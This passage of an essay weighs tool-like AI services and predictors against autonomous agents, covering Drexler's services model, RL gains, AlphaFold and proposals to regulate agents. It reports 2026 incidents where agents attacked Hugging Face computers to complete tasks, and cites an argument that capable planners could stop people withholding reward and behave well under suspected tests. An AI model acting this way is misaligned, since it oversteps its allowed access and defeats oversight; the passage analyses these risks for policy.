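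Ngo's other main concern is the service that coordinates the rest. To run a large project, it would need to understand the world broadly, plan far ahead and supervise the work for a long time. Such a coordinator would closely resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Economic pressure would make this worse, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategic advice she receives. It may instead tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

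Shah had a similar objection based on the history of machine learning. In vision and language, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten systems that people assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't combine the services into a general agent as soon as they could. He suggested that a builder could take the strategic planning service, remove whatever makes its plans readable for people, and send the plans directly to other machines. Shah answered that current techniques produce systems that plan over limited periods, and that nobody knew how to extend them to open-ended planning. His intuition was that this was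 harder than the other breakthroughs Drexler's services would need, but he acknowledged that he couldn't fully explain why.

Language models have since given both sides some support. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report had suggested that developers would train a new model for each task, while Ngo had predicted that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient. But companies still mostly give these general models limited tasks and connect them to separate tools, which is closer to Drexler's description than to a single agent with one lasting goal.

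The 2026 incidents count against another part of Drexler's case, his expectation that optimisation for a limited task would eliminate irrelevant behaviour because it wastes effort. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had limited tasks. When they couldn't complete them, they treated outside computers as a possible means of passing, so giving a system a task with a definite end does not by itself limit what it will do to finish.

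### What people buy and what works

AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because customers pay for agents, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. This shows that customers will pay for an agent, but not how much of the benefit depended on the program acting by itself.

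Advice is also popular. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified messages from ordinary users and found that about 49% asked for information or advice. Another 40% asked the model to produce something, usually a piece of writing, and the rest mostly expressed feelings or made conversation. The study left out business accounts and programs that call the model automatically, where one would expect to find most agents.

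DeepSeek's experiment with a base model showed that RL makes a large difference on hard problems. But part of the gain may come from finding good answers more reliably, rather than from new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), giving both many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems.

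If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. The non-agentic approach would then work if a program could reliably pick out the correct answer, but it would use far more computing power. Repeated sampling is not always a substitute for RL training, however. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that models given longer RL training could solve some problems that the base model failed on however many attempts it had.

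Sampling is even less useful for long tasks. To repair a large program, a model needs to run the code and respond to what happens, and 64 separate guesses at the whole repair may all fail at the same early step. A predictor therefore can't easily match agents' growing time horizons by answering the same question more often.

Pure predictors lead in some scientific fields. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. In weather forecasting, *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes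 GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and took under a minute to produce a ten-day forecast.

Both fields suit predictors unusually well. People had already done the experiments and taken the measurements, so the systems did not need to collect data by acting. The answers are also easy to check, and the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. These successes show that a system can outperform people at a valuable scientific task without acting. However, an agent can use AlphaFold as a tool, so predictors may not outperform agents that have access to them.

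### Earning more and being needed

Gwern's argument is much stronger as a prediction about what companies will build than as evidence about whether people need agents to get the benefits they want from AI. For example, YouTube's change of algorithm may have increased viewing, but this doesn't show that viewers were better off.

Some agents are valuable only because rivals have them. A trading firm that becomes a millisecond faster than its competitors can take their profits, but if every firm speeds up by the same amount, their positions stay the same and the public gains very little. Each firm still has a strong reason to use an agent, even though the firms might lose almost nothing if they all agreed to go slower. Military competition has the same structure, with much higher stakes.

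Amdahl's law implies that speeding up one step of a process saves little time if that step is a small share of the total. Human review in medicine can be such a step. Suppose an AI system proposes a cancer drug, a committee reviews the plan for two weeks, and the clinical trials take five years. Removing the committee would shorten the process by less than 1%. Review would cause much more delay if the AI system had to wait for approval of each of thousands of small laboratory decisions. A hospital could let a program control the laboratory equipment within fixed limits and let people decide which drugs to test.

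Agents are hard to replace when a task requires reacting faster than a person can, as in steering a car away from a collision. They are also useful when a task has so many steps that reviewing them would take as long as doing the work. The case for non-agentic tools is therefore stronger for discovery and major decisions than for long digital tasks, where agents are improving fastest and companies have the most to gain. Even for tasks that favor agents, a general system with an open-ended goal is seldom necessary.

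### Agreements not to build agents

If agents are profitable even where they aren't needed, governments could restrict them. Byrnes thought some agreement would be necessary whatever kind of AI people built, since any safe system will probably have a more powerful and less safe alternative. He proposed stopping at oracles, because that limit would be easier to enforce than one between different kinds of agent. An inspector could in principle verify that an advanced system only displays text and images on a screen, whereas "low-impact" and "norm-following" are much vaguer standards.

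Byrnes also wanted a technical barrier between permitted and forbidden systems. A rogue employee could remove the restraints from a cautious agent fairly easily, but would have to do more work to turn an oracle into an agent. He acknowledged that this barrier might be low, and AutoGPT later showed that it can be.

Commenters on Byrnes's post doubted that the rule would stay clear in practice. People might remain officially in charge while approving everything the system recommended. A company could describe each upgrade as one more improvement to a narrow system, especially if its competitors were upgrading too. When a commenter asked about a voice assistant that can phone an ambulance, Byrnes classified it as an agent. The rule is clear in this case, but it would forbid an advanced assistant from doing something most people would want.

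*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, proposes a narrower ban. Governments would forbid developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and would control the resources needed to build them. These agents choose the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. The article argues that a sufficiently capable one could secure its reward by preventing people from withholding it, and that testing would not reliably reveal this because the agent might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

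Governments could arguably enforce this because frontier training takes large data centres and specialised chips, which officials can monitor before a dangerous system exists. The main difficulty is that most of the expensive training may already be complete in a permitted predictor. DeepSeek said the extra training that produced R1 cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the base model's main training run. Anyone who obtained a powerful base model could add RL for much less than the model cost to build, so regulators would have to control access to predictors as well.

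*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as systems become more autonomous and users give up control. It ranks systems from models with no influence over what a program does next to agents that write and run new code without human constraints. It opposes only the last kind. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people found the mistake by checking other sources.

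A company could apply this limit through permissions that stop an agent from running code or reaching a network without approval, and auditors could inspect those permissions. But a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them, and AutoGPT's users could switch approval off. Companies already sell coding agents that write and run their own programs. A ban on full autonomy would have to specify which constraints are enough, and companies would have an incentive to adopt the weakest ones that qualify.

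*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who directs the Future of Life Institute, makes the broadest proposal. Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage tools that lack at least one of these. He suggests limiting training to 10²⁷ calculations and running systems to 10²⁰ calculations a second. Governments could enforce these limits through the chips themselves, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres use a lot of electricity.

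Computing power is easier to measure than agency, but a limit on it would sometimes restrict the wrong systems. It would stop a very large predictor with no goals and permit a smaller agent that had become dangerous through better algorithms. In 2019, a commenter on Byrnes's post suggested restricting chips but warned that if chips kept improving while the limits were in force, a developer who broke the limits could make a very sudden leap in capability.

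Aguirre would also hold companies strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million more than a tool but has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a company that had to pay for it would choose the tool. But if the company had only $300 million to lose before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $6 million and it would choose the agent. Compulsory insurance could correct this for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

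All these restrictions also depend on countries that don't trust each other. Ngo considered global coordination too unreliable to permanently prevent people from building open-ended agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* shares this doubt, because machine-learning researchers love making things. It considers the opposite policy of building agents sooner, before the agents would have even better planning tools. That would give up the chance of delay to avoid a sudden jump of unknown size. Drexler expected that someone would build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, but he thought advanced security services might help contain it. He also acknowledged that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, but any agreement to permit the services and forbid the agents would have to draw one.
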